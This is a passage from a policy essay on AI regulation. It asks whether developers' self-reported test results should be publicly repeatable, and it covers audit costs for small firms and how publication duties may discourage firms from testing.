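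The SAFE AI Act comes closest of the three to a full check of self-reported results, because government evaluators inside a company, though not the public, could re-run a test with the same system and settings.

### The case for letting the public repeat tests

*Required Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, argues that independent evaluations, where warranted, provide a check on false claims and encourage better testing. That supports outside checks in general. The argument for making them public is that regulators may miss problems when no one else can look. New York City's regulator noticed far fewer possible violations in the published hiring audits than the state comptroller's staff did. If the audits had been confidential, the comptroller might never have reviewed them.

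Public records also outlast any one reviewer's attention, which is how an outside economist could find ProPublica's sampling error years after the original dispute.

Private auditors also have weaknesses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". If nobody else can test an audit certificate, it is useful to the company in court even if the audit was poor. A careless auditor risks embarrassment if outsiders can repeat part of the work.

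### The case against, and the cost to small firms

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that fixed the harness, the judge model and the number of trials could be out of date within a year. This concern applies much less to a duty to release the records of whatever test the firm chose to run, because that duty doesn't prescribe a method.

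Other critics say the field is not ready. BSA, a software trade group, called California's framework for verification organisations premature even after the legislature had made audits optional. NTIA reports objections that standards are lacking, and NIST's guidance on benchmark testing is still a draft. However, a reader can recompute an impact ratio from 200 rows without an agreed standard.

Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another group thought audit costs were modest compared with development costs. A $200,000 audit would cost a hiring vendor with $2 million in annual revenue 10% of that revenue, but a developer with $500 million only 0.04%. Repeating work on advanced models can also be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident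 used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

The laws on advanced models spare small firms the heaviest duties. Besides the $500 million revenue threshold, Illinois covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, the people drafting the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Small firms are more exposed to legal duties in hiring, where a tool can affect thousands of applicants whatever the vendor's revenue.

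Releasing existing records costs far less than commissioning a new audit. A vendor that has tested its tool on 200 applicants already has the rows and the code, so its main expenses are describing the data and protecting the applicants' privacy. Letting outsiders re-run the tool costs more. To lower audit costs, NTIA suggests, among other measures, letting auditors run specific queries on the data without receiving all of it, which would also reduce the privacy problem.

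### Would firms test less?

A firm that must publish every result has a reason to avoid tests that might reveal flaws. Suppose an optional test has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw. Finding the flaw before launch would save the developer $3 million in later damage, but publishing the result would cost $4 million in lost sales. On average, the developer would gain 0.2 × ($3 million − $4 million) = −$0.2 million from the test, so it skips the test and any flaw reaches users. If the developer could keep the result private, the test would be worth $0.6 million on average.

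Making the important tests compulsory helps stop developers from avoiding bad results by not testing. The EU does this in general terms for the most capable models. The US state laws leave more room for avoidance because each developer writes its own framework. Illinois can fine a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Illinois limits this somewhat by requiring developers to publish a justification whenever they materially change their frameworks.

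The timing of publication also matters. If the developer in the example could fix the flaw, repeat the test and publish both results together, the lost sales might fall to $1 million. The test would then be worth 0.2 × ($3 million − $1 million) = $0.4 million, and the developer would run it.

A legislature could also attach different duties to different tests. For exploratory tests, a firm would have only an evidence duty, so that a regulator could later find out what the firm knew. For any result it advertises or cites as a reason to release a system, the firm would have a public repetition duty, unless the test items are dangerous or personal. To avoid publishing, the firm would have to give up the claim. Some firms would stop advertising safety results, which would leave customers with less information but also fewer figures they cannot check.
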